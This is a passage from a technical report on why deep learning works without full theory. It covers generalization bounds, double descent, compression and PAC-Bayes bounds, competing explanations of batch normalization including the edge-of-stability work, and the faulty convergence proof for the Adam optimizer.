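In one example, each input has a signal, which reveals the label, and a noise part with a very large number of dimensions. One step of gradient descent trains a linear classifier by adding up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With suitable numbers, the signal contributes $+4$ to the score for the correct label. The noise in a new input is almost at right angles to all the noise in the training set, so it contributes nearly nothing, and the classifier labels new inputs correctly almost every time. On a training input, the noise matches its own copy in the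 sum and adds about 32, for a total of about 36.

If we reverse the noise in every training input but keep the signals and labels, the score becomes $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets the whole reversed set wrong. But the reversed set was as likely to be drawn as the original. So for almost any training set, the algorithm could have produced a classifier that is wrong on all of that set and right on nearly all new data. A uniform convergence bound has to cover that classifier, so any such bound on the gap between training error and true error is close to 100%, even though the true error is close to zero.

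The construction shows that a standard method of proof can fail completely on an algorithm that works. But the classifiers that cause the failure do worse on the sample than on new data, and users mainly need protection from the opposite error, so a one-sided bound could still work in this example. For real networks that fit their data exactly, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, conclude that norm and margin bounds are typically vacuous.

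### Double descent and benign overfitting

Textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped curve as a model's capacity grows. The error first falls, because the model can represent more of the real pattern, and then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the curve can turn down again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks near the point where the model has just enough capacity to fit the training data exactly, then falls as capacity increases further, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

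Linear models suggest a reason for the second fall in test error. With as many parameters as examples, there is usually only one exact fit, and every error in the data distorts it. With more parameters, there are infinitely many exact fits, and the training method determines which one results. Suppose a model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ has one training example, with $x_1=x_2=1$ and a target of 2. The parameters $(2,0)$, $(5,-3)$ and $(1,1)$ all fit it. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ changes both parameters equally at every step, so it ends at $(1,1)$, the exact fit with the smallest norm. In general, gradient descent from zero on a linear model reaches the smallest-norm exact fit, and adding parameters can make that fit smoother.

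Peter Bartlett and colleagues studied when an exact fit to noisy data does little harm, which they called benign overfitting. In the linear models they analysed, the fitted function is the sum of a simple part, which makes the predictions, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise and hardly affects predictions on new inputs. A model can therefore fit noise and still predict well. But fitting noise also limits how small a bound on the gap between training and test error can be. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible classifier disagrees with about 10% of new labels. A network with zero training error then has a gap of at least about 10 points, however much data it has, and no valid bound on the gap can be smaller than that.

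These results describe the phenomenon better than they explain why it occurs in deep networks. The linear analysis shows which exact fit gradient descent reaches, but whether that fit generalizes well depends on the data. Wilson traces double descent to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, before deep learning, and Belkin's paper also reports it in random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Alicia Curth and colleagues have argued that in several of the simpler methods the second descent disappears when capacity is measured by an effective number of parameters, though Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this argument did not address deep networks.

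### Bounds based on compression

The bounds that do work for large networks depend on which model training finds, and not on how many it could have found. The bound for a finite set of candidates, at the start of the report, divides the allowed chance of failure $\delta$ equally among them. The shares do not have to be equal. Suppose that, before seeing the data, a theorist gives each candidate $h$ a share $P(h)$, with all the shares adding up to at most one. Almost the same proof then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

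$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2N}}$$

A candidate model $h$ with a large share $P(h)$ gets a tight bound even if there are infinitely many other candidates. One way to set the shares is by file size. If a file of $C$ bits can describe the model, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C\ln 2+2\ln C$, so models that compress well get better guarantees.

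The compression has to be extreme. The small Inception network has 1.65 million parameters, and at 32 bits each the last term of the bound would be about 1,900% on CIFAR-10. The whole model would have to fit into about 1,400 bits, or 177 bytes, to reduce that term to 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues trained networks so that a few numbers determine all of their parameters, which let them prove in 2022 that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

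PAC-Bayes bounds, the kind that Dziugaite and Roy used, apply the same idea to a probability distribution $Q$ over networks. He and Tao give a standard form, in which the errors are averages over $Q$:

$$\mathrm{err}_D(Q) \le \mathrm{err}_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(N/\delta)}{2(N-1)}}$$

KL divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from the distribution $P$ fixed in advance. Dziugaite and Roy's bound was about nine times the trained network's measured error, but Wilson notes that it became vacuous when they trained on random labels. A measure of generalization should worsen in this way, but capacity bounds cannot because they are the same for real and random labels.

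Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so they need a different loss, measured in bits, and a confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large. A bound on this loss can be non-vacuous and still guarantee very little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The bound counts as non-vacuous because uniform guessing among the model's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 15.62 bits. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, equivalent to guessing among about 165 equally likely tokens, but the bound guarantees only the equivalent of guessing among about 29,000.

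*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds so far for the initial training of language models with billions of parameters. The models were trained on web text, and the loss is the usual one for predicting the next token. The method compresses the training process rather than the finished parameters. A "student" model generates candidate training texts, and a "teacher" model, itself trained on real data, selects which ones the student learns from. Anyone with the same starting model and random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the compressed file only has to record the teacher's choices. These take few bits when the two models nearly agree. For models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, the file takes about one bit per parameter, and the bounds get tighter as the models grow. However, the bounds apply to the student, which is an approximate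 copy of the teacher.

Other bounds cover more specific uses. Zhu and colleagues prove lower bounds on a model's average accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, and their guaranteed accuracies are 9–51% above the model's measured accuracy before the extra training. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026) covers language models that grade other outputs. It uses labeled examples and a loss between 0 and 1, and assumes the examples are all drawn independently from one source.

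### Was it ever a mystery?

Zhang and colleagues wrote at the end of their paper that nobody had found a precise measure by which these enormous networks are simple. Wilson argues that one already existed. The bound with unequal shares goes back to ideas from the 1980s, and PAC-Bayes to the 1990s. Both allow a model class of any size, provided that training finds a model that fits the data and compresses well. He thinks that a learner should be very flexible but have a "soft" preference for simple solutions, and that large networks fit this description.

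Wilson supports this with models much simpler than neural networks. One is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$ and $\gamma>1$, so higher powers are penalized more. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. Another, a Gaussian process, reproduces the experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. He also cites evidence that gradient descent is not essential. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until they fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalized competitively. If so, most networks that fit real data may generalize well.

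Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this explanation is incomplete. In the older theory, small classes of models provably have small generalization gaps, whatever the data. The newer accounts rely instead on the simplicity of individual models, which depends on the language used to describe them. The bound is equally valid if the theorist gives the largest share to some bizarre network. It is tight for simple models only when they fit the data, and whether they do depends on the world, so the theorem can't establish it. Damien Teney and colleagues have found tasks, such as learning from tables of data, on which the usual preference for simplicity is not the best one.

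They overstate the case in their abstract when they say the new accounts lack a provable connection to generalization, because the bound above does apply to an individual model that has been given a share in advance. They make a stronger point in a footnote about such bounds. The theorem shows that a compressible network with a low training error will generalize, but it doesn't explain why training on photographs or text produces such networks. Wilson himself calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favor compressible solutions more strongly. Simon and colleagues similarly think the preference for simple functions is an important part of the answer, but that nobody has yet worked out how architecture, training and data produce it.

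Recent measurements support a link between compression and generalization but don't settle the cause. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) computes a network's complexity from the course of its training and finds that this complexity has a correlation above 0.9 with the generalization gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its theorem covers only a fixed, finite test set. Wilson is right that the basic mathematics was available before deep learning became popular, but researchers computed informative bounds for large networks only after those networks were working.

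### What a tight bound leaves open

A developer who only wants to know a network's error can estimate it more easily by setting aside some examples, training on the rest and counting the mistakes on the examples set aside. The simplest bound in the first section applies to that count, and 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the true error to within about two percentage points. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the best theoretical bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than such estimates. Those bounds are mainly useful for helping to explain generalization.

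Both methods limit only the average error rate. If a system answers a million questions a day with a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%, it may give 10,000 wrong answers a day, and the worst of them could all concern medical emergencies. Showing that a failure is rarer than one in a million takes far more data. Doing so with 95% confidence requires about three million independent tests, even if the system passes them all.

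Distribution shift also undermines both methods. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude live software tools that change over time and environments that shift between training and use. Their bound for a new source of data needs no compression, but it requires a labeled sample from that source. A developer can collect such a sample for a known change, such as a new hospital or a new language, but not for situations that have not yet arisen, and attackers choose their inputs because the system fails on them.

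## Batch normalization: a working technique with a refuted explanation

Batch normalization rescales the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network, and it makes many networks train much faster. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the technique along with an explanation of why it works. By 2018 most deep learning models used it by default, but experiments published that year contradicted the explanation. Rahimi also complained about it in the alchemy talk. The puzzle is mainly why gradient descent reaches a low training loss so quickly with batch normalization, rather than how well the trained network does on new data.

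### What the technique does

Networks usually train on small batches of examples. Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be the values of one unit on the $m$ examples in a batch. Batch normalization computes their mean and variance and replaces each value $x_i$ with $y_i$:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m x_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m (x_i-\mu)^2,\qquad y_i=\gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

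The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with its other parameters, so it can still give the unit whatever scale and offset are useful.

Suppose a unit has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch of four. The mean is 5 and the variance is also 5, so with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ the normalized values are about $-1.34$, $-0.45$, $0.45$ and $1.34$. If the parameters feeding the unit double, its values become 4, 8, 12 and 16, but the normalized values stay the same.

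The output for an example depends on the other examples in its batch. With a batch of one, $x_1$ equals the mean and the output is always $\beta$. Once trained, the network therefore uses averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ collected during training.

Adding batch normalization to a leading image classifier let Ioffe and Szegedy reach its original accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. An ensemble of normalized networks then beat the best published result on ImageNet, with the correct label missing from its top five guesses on 4.82% of the test images.

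### Internal covariate shift

During training, the distribution of each layer's inputs keeps changing because the parameters of the layers before it change at every step. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift. They argued that it slows training because it requires low learning rates and carefully chosen starting parameters. In their account, normalization helps by keeping the mean and variance of each layer's inputs steady.

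Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use internal covariate shift as an example of speculation presented as explanation. *Batch Normalization* defines the shift as a "change in the distribution of network activations". There are many ways to measure such a change, and Ioffe and Szegedy did not choose one, so nobody could check whether normalization reduced the shift. The name was also misleading. In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, but Ioffe and Szegedy used it for any change in the inputs.

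Other researchers soon repeated the idea as fact. Lipton and Steinhardt quote a 2015 paper by Hyeonwoo Noh and colleagues that called it "well known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train. Researchers were also designing new techniques based on this untested explanation. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and proposes a new way to solve it.

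### Two tests of the explanation

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the output of each normalization layer. The noise had a non-zero mean and a variance other than one, both of which changed at every step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting. The noisy network trained almost as fast as the ordinary normalized one and much better than a network without normalization, even though its layers' inputs were less stable than the unnormalized network's.

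This is strong evidence that normalization does not work by keeping the inputs stable. It does not show that unstable inputs are harmless, because the same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all. In the normalized network, each later normalization layer could undo part of the disturbance.

For the second test, Santurkar and colleagues defined the missing measure of shift. Training updates each layer using its gradient, so they measured how much that gradient changes when the earlier layers are updated. Let $G_i$ be the gradient for layer $i$ before a training step, and $G_i'$ the gradient for the same layer, on the same examples, after only the earlier layers have been updated. The shift is the distance $\|G_i-G_i'\|$.

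Suppose a two-layer network computes $w_2w_1x$ and should output 1 when $x=1$, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$. At $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$, the gradient for the second layer is $(w_1w_2-1)w_1=1$. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves $w_1$ to 0.8, which changes the second layer's gradient to $(1.6-1)\times 0.8=0.48$. The shift is 0.52, so the second layer's step, computed from the old gradient, is roughly twice as large as the new gradient would give.

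If the explanation were right, normalization should reduce this quantity. Santurkar and colleagues found that it was often larger in normalized networks. The clearest case was a 25-layer network without nonlinear units. Without normalization, the shift was almost zero throughout training. With normalization, the gradients before and after the earlier layers were updated were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better. Ioffe and Szegedy had given no measure of the shift themselves. They may have had a different one in mind, but the noise experiment counts against the most natural alternative, the stability of the mean and variance.

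### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that normalization makes the loss surface smoother. On a smooth surface the gradient changes slowly from place to place, so it remains a good guide over a long step. Formally, the gradient is smooth with constant $K$ if

$$\|\nabla L(w)-\nabla L(w')\|\le K\|w-w'\|$$

for any two settings $w$ and $w'$ of the parameters. A smaller $K$ means a smoother surface.

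They supported this with measurements and a theorem. At many points in training, they moved along the gradient direction and recorded how the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed up to nearly a hundred times less in the normalized network. They also tried other ways of rescaling a layer's values, which made the distribution of inputs shift more than in an unnormalized network. Networks using these methods still trained about as well as those using batch normalization, and the methods smoothed the loss surface by a similar amount, which is hard to reconcile with the original explanation.

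The theorem compares a network with a copy that has one extra normalization layer and otherwise the same parameters. Under certain conditions, the loss and its gradient change more slowly in the copy. But the two networks' parameters soon diverge during training, and the speed of training depends on the loss surface along each network's path. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the surface is smoother along the normalized network's path, and researchers can find out only by measuring it.

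### The step-size rule

The standard argument for why smoothness should matter uses the simplest possible loss, $L(x)=\frac{1}{2}ax^2$, where $a>0$ is the curvature. The gradient is $ax$, so with learning rate $\eta$, also called the step size, gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta a x_t=(1-\eta a)\,x_t$$

Each step multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta a$. The values shrink towards the minimum at zero only if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires

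$$a<\frac{2}{\eta}$$

With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, the factor is $-0.5$, so $x$ jumps from side to side of the minimum but gets closer each time. At exactly 20, $x$ jumps between the same two points forever. At 21, the factor is $-1.1$, and after 50 steps $x$ is more than 100 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

With many parameters, a quadratic loss has a curvature in each of several perpendicular directions, and gradient descent behaves along each one as it does with a single parameter. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, therefore determines whether descent is stable. In a neural network, the sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it changes as the parameters change. Classical proofs that gradient descent works assume that the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$ throughout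 training, where $\eta$ is the step size. If normalization lowered the sharpness, it would permit larger steps, which would explain the faster training.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during training with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from all the training examples and so has no random variation from step to step. In nearly every network they tried, the sharpness rose steadily until it reached $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above that value for most of the remaining training. They called the rise progressive sharpening and the later regime the edge of stability.

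One example is a small network trained on 5,000 images with a step size of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, as the quadratic model predicts. The swings grew, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. It then came back down and kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, whereas on a quadratic it would have grown without end. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size partway through from $2/200$ to $2/300$. The sharpness immediately began to climb towards the new limit of 300, so the larger step size had evidently been holding it down.

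Smaller steps can avoid this regime, but training then takes many more steps. When Cohen and colleagues simulated training a standard image network with batch normalization in almost infinitely small steps, the sharpness peaked at 2,228. Staying below the limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

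The classical convergence proofs are therefore correct, but they do not apply to these runs because their assumption about sharpness is false at any practical step size. Training still succeeds without the guarantee those proofs would provide.

### What the measurements show for normalized networks

These results are hard to reconcile with the smoothness explanation. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness settles at about $2/\eta$ in networks with and without batch normalization, though at very small step sizes they saw this in normalized networks only when they measured sharpness between successive steps. If the step size fixes the sharpness in both kinds of network, normalization cannot be speeding up full-batch training by lowering the sharpness along the training path.

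Santurkar and colleagues had used a slightly different quantity, effective smoothness, which is the largest change in the gradient per unit of distance along the direction of the step. Cohen and colleagues measured this too, on one network with and without normalization, and it also jumped to $2/\eta$ in both cases. They then pointed out the same pattern in the original data. Santurkar and colleagues had trained with a step size of 0.1, which makes $2/\eta$ equal to 20, and in their plot the effective smoothness of both networks hovers around that value. It is steadier in the normalized network but not lower.

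The other main evidence came from the network without nonlinear units, whose surface looked much rougher without normalization. Santurkar and colleagues had measured the gradient over a distance 30 times as long as the actual training step. When Cohen and colleagues repeated the measurement over one step, the difference disappeared. They acknowledged that the longer measurement might explain why normalized networks tolerate larger step sizes. That part of the smoothness explanation still seems plausible. Normalization may well make the surface smoother further out, though not along the path the network follows.

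The simulations with tiny steps also show how far the Hessian's sharpness rises when the step size does not limit it.

| Network | Batch normalization | Sharpness at start | Highest sharpness | Accuracy when the run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Yes | 6.4 | 2,228 | 99% |
| VGG | No | 0.6 | 2,462 | 37.1% |
| ResNet | Yes | 1.1 | 761 | 43.2% |

*Results from Cohen and colleagues (2021) on CIFAR-10. VGG and ResNet are standard image networks.*

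The normalized VGG started out ten times as sharp as the unnormalized one. But the unnormalized network's sharpness passed 2,400 before the network reached 40% accuracy, while the normalized network's sharpness stayed below that level until it had learned almost the whole training set. Normalization may therefore slow the rise in sharpness, but the evidence is weak because each network was run only once and the two runs stopped at different stages.

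All of this concerns full-batch training, but engineers almost always use small batches. With small batches, the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, and it stays lower when the batches are smaller. Even in the full-batch experiments, the normalized network trained faster at every step size Cohen and colleagues tried, so the benefit remained after they removed the proposed reason for it.

### Self-stabilization and central flows

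Why does training at the edge of stability not blow up? In 2023 Alex Damian and colleagues found an answer in a term that the usual analysis leaves out. Suppose the parameters are swinging around a central point $\bar w$, and are currently a distance $x$ away from it along the sharpest direction $u$. Writing $S$ for the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+x\,S(\bar w)\,u+\tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

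The quadratic model contains the first two terms. The second changes sign with $x$ and produces the swings. The third depends on $x^2$, so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and following it downhill always lowers the sharpness. Small swings barely change the sharpness, but doubling their size quadruples this effect. When the swings grow too large, they move the network to a flatter region, where they shrink. Damian and colleagues called this self-stabilization.

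A loss with two parameters shows the cycle:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}yx^2-\varepsilon y$$

This is a valley along the line $x=0$ that slopes gently down as $y$ increases, and its sharpness on the valley floor is $y$. Each step multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta y$ and adds $\eta(\varepsilon-x^2/2)$ to $y$. With $\eta=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit on sharpness is about 6.67. While $x$ is tiny, $y$ rises by about 0.003 per step. Once $y$ passes 6.67, $x$ flips sign at each step and grows. When $x$ is more than about 0.14 from zero, $x^2/2$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, so $y$ falls until it is back under the limit and $x$ shrinks again.

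Following every swing in a real network is much harder, because several directions can reach the limit together and interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, described the average path instead. Averaging the gradient over the swings removes the term that changes sign and leaves

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

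where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings. To find it, they used the observation that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$. Only one value makes the downward push on the sharpness cancel its natural rise exactly:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla S(w),-\nabla L(w)\rangle}{\|\nabla S(w)\|^2}$$

In the two-parameter example this gives $\sigma^2=2\varepsilon$, or a typical swing of 0.14, which agrees with the turning point above. The resulting curve, the central flow, always moves downhill as far as it can without raising the sharpness past the limit. At that point the example has no other direction in which to reduce its loss, but a real network has many. The loss along the central flow falls steadily, and the visible ups and downs come from the swings around it.

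Cohen and colleagues derived the flow informally and judged it by its numerical predictions, which matched the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks closely over long stretches of training. The flow is a good example of accurate prediction without a guarantee. It covers only full-batch training, and it assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it.

Three papers from 2026 gave the flow a stronger theoretical basis. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) removed the assumption that the sharpness stays at the limit. Its model tracks the center, direction and size of the swings with three linked equations, which make the sharpness settle at $2/\eta$. The model requires a loss with three continuous derivatives, which networks built from $\max(0,z)$ units do not strictly have, and Marion left the exact conditions for the derivation open.

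Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, found a setting in which the central flow is the limit of gradient descent. He assumed that the loss is the sum of a steep valley and a gentle slope of size $\varepsilon$ along its floor, as in the example above, but with two extra terms that make the cycles die down and keep $x$ from getting stuck at zero. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the motion separates into fast swings, slower cycles of self-stabilization and a very slow drift, which is the central flow. The derivation assumes that the path converges and that its limit stays where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. Berthier gave artificial examples in which the second assumption fails and the central flow makes the wrong prediction. He described his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, since his method does not bound the error.

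Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived the central flow and a competing model from a single function of two successive points $w$ and $w'$:

$$A(w,w')=L(w)+L(w')-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|w-w'\|^2$$

Setting its derivatives to zero gives the points where gradient descent stops moving and the pairs of points between which it alternates indefinitely. Regis and Chewi derived the central flow by replacing the loss with a local quadratic approximation and requiring the limit on sharpness to keep holding. They extended it to training methods with momentum, including Adam, which the next section covers.

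This work explains how gradient descent handles a limit that applies to both normalized and unnormalized networks, but not why normalized networks make more progress at that limit.

### Transformers without normalization layers

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, mostly use layer normalization or a simplified form of it. Layer normalization uses nearly the same formula as batch normalization, but computes the mean and variance over the features of a single token instead of over a batch of examples. For years, almost every new design kept some kind of normalization layer.

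Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced these layers with a function that computes no mean or variance at all:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

The function $\tanh$ is S-shaped, nearly straight around zero and flat at the ends. The network learns $\alpha$. The idea came from plots of trained normalization layers' inputs against their outputs. About 99% of the points lay on a nearly straight stretch, while the layers squashed the few extreme values.

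The replacement worked about as well as normalization. A vision transformer scored 82.5% on ImageNet with the replacement and 82.3% with normalization. Zhu and colleagues also trained LLaMA language models at four sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens. At each size, the two versions had the same average score on 15 tasks to three decimal places, and their training losses differed by at most 0.01. The language models needed some tuning of the starting value of $\alpha$.

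With the $\tanh$ removed and only the scaling kept, the vision transformer reached 61.0% and then diverged. Other methods can also keep training stable, though. In a separate experiment, one that limits the size of the weights also matched layer normalization. The new layer also reproduces part of the normalization it replaces, since the learned $\alpha$ closely follows one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs.

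In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested which features matter in a function that replaces normalization. The best functions were centered on zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs, and either always increasing or always decreasing. Training failed with a straight line, but the same line cut off at $\pm1$ reached 82.2% on ImageNet. Their best function, another S-shaped curve, reached 82.8%. It fitted the training data less closely than layer normalization did, so its advantage came from better generalization. They still suggested that centering the outputs on zero "could reduce internal covariate shifts", although experiments seven years earlier had found evidence against that explanation.

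### Why normalization helps

The effect of batch normalization with the firmest mathematical basis follows from its formula. Doubling the weights that feed a normalized unit leaves its output unchanged, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$. So if $w$ stands for those weights, $L(cw)=L(w)$ for any positive $c$. Differentiating once and then twice shows that multiplying the weights by $c$ divides the gradient by $c$ and the curvature by $c^2$. The gradient $g$ is also perpendicular to $w$, since moving along $w$ does not change the loss. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the weights after a step is

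$$\|w-\eta g\|^2=\|w\|^2+\eta^2\|g\|^2$$

so every step makes the weights longer. If the learning rate is too high, the weights grow quickly, which reduces the curvature and makes later steps smaller in proportion to the weights. To some extent, then, the network corrects a badly chosen learning rate by itself. This fits Ioffe and Szegedy's original observation that normalized networks tolerate much higher learning rates and less careful starting values.

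Researchers still don't know how much of the speed-up comes from this effect. Zhu and colleagues list several other proposals, including steadier gradients across many layers and fewer extreme eigenvalues in the Hessian, and these may all describe the same thing. The transformer experiments suggest that a network needs control over the size of its internal values, and that computing means and variances is one way to get it. That conclusion may not carry over to batch normalization. In preliminary tests, Zhu and colleagues had trouble using their function in place of batch normalization in ResNets. However, other researchers had already trained ResNets without batch normalization by combining careful starting values, limits on the weights and limits on the size of the gradients.

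## Adam: a widely used optimizer with a false convergence theorem

Adam is the algorithm that trains most large language models. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced it in *Adam*, with a theorem stating that it converges on a class of simple problems. In 2018, other researchers published a counterexample showing that the theorem was false, but by then Adam was a standard tool, and engineers kept using it.

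### How Adam works

Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for every parameter, which is awkward when some gradients are thousands of times larger than others. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter and uses them to set the size of its step. If $g_t$ is the parameter's gradient at step $t$, the averages are

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

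and the parameter $\theta$ changes by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $v_t$ is a running average of its square, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The parameters $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both between 0 and 1, control how slowly older gradients lose weight in these averages. Kingma and Ba recommended a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001, with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. With these values, $m_t$ reflects roughly the last ten gradients and $v_t$ roughly the last thousand.

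Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects them by dividing $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$. The rounding bug in the alchemy talk made the second divisor zero.

Suppose one parameter's gradient is always 100 and another's is always 0.01. Adam moves both by 0.001 per step, because dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ cancels the gradient's scale. If a gradient instead alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, $m_t$ stays close to zero, so the steps shrink to about 5% of that size.

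### The convergence claim

Kingma and Ba analysed Adam as a method of online learning, in which an algorithm makes a series of choices and learns the cost of each one afterwards. In round $t$ it chooses a point $x_t$, then sees a loss function $f_t$ and incurs the loss $f_t(x_t)$. Its regret after $T$ rounds is the loss it has accumulated beyond that of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_t)-\min_x\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x)$$

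If the average regret $R(T)/T$ shrinks to zero, the algorithm eventually does as well per round as someone who knew the best fixed point from the start. Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, which would make the upper bound on its average regret one tenth as high after 10,000 rounds as after 100.

The theorem assumed that the losses are convex (bowl-shaped or straight), that gradients and distances are bounded, that the learning rate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and that $\beta_1$ decays towards zero. Neural networks have non-convex losses, as Kingma and Ba acknowledged, and engineers normally keep $\beta_1$ constant, so even a correct proof would not have covered the neural networks that made Adam popular.

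### The error in the proof

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, traced the main error to a sum of the form

$$\sum_{t}(x_t-x^*)^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{v_t}}{\eta_t}-\frac{\sqrt{v_{t-1}}}{\eta_{t-1}}\right)$$

where $x^*$ is the best fixed point. The proof replaces each squared distance with the largest possible one, after which almost all the terms in the brackets cancel. Replacing a number with a larger one gives a valid upper limit only if the bracket it multiplies is not negative. The bracket is the change in the inverse of the effective learning rate, $\eta_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, so the proof works only if that rate never rises.

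Adam's effective step size, $\eta_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, can rise when small gradients follow a large one, because $v_t$, a running average of squared gradients, falls. With $\beta_2=0.999$ and a gradient of zero, $v_t$ falls by 0.1% per round, which outweighs the planned decline in $\eta_t$ after about the thousandth round. The effective step size never rises in plain gradient descent or in AdaGrad, an older method that weights all past gradients equally.

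A faulty proof can still have a true conclusion, so Reddi and colleagues also constructed problems on which Adam fails. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, used an especially simple version. The algorithm chooses a number $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the losses repeat every three rounds:

$$(2+\delta)x,\quad -x,\quad -x$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. The three losses add up to $\delta x$, so the best fixed choice is $x=-1$.

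With both memory parameters set to zero, $m_t=g_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}=|g_t|$, so, ignoring $\epsilon$, Adam's step is $-\eta_t$ times the sign of the gradient. The steep slope moves $x$ one step to the left, and the two shallow slopes move it two steps to the right. Adam therefore drifts to $x=1$, the worst point. There it loses $\delta$ every three rounds, while the best fixed choice would gain $\delta$, so its average regret per round tends to $2\delta/3$ rather than zero. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slopes, so with a constant learning rate $\eta$ it moves left by $\eta\delta$ in each cycle, toward the best point.

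When $v_t$ averages over more rounds, it varies less from round to round, but it is still largest in the round with the steep slope. Adam therefore divides the push to the left by slightly more than the pushes to the right, and if $\delta$ is small enough, $x$ still drifts the wrong way.

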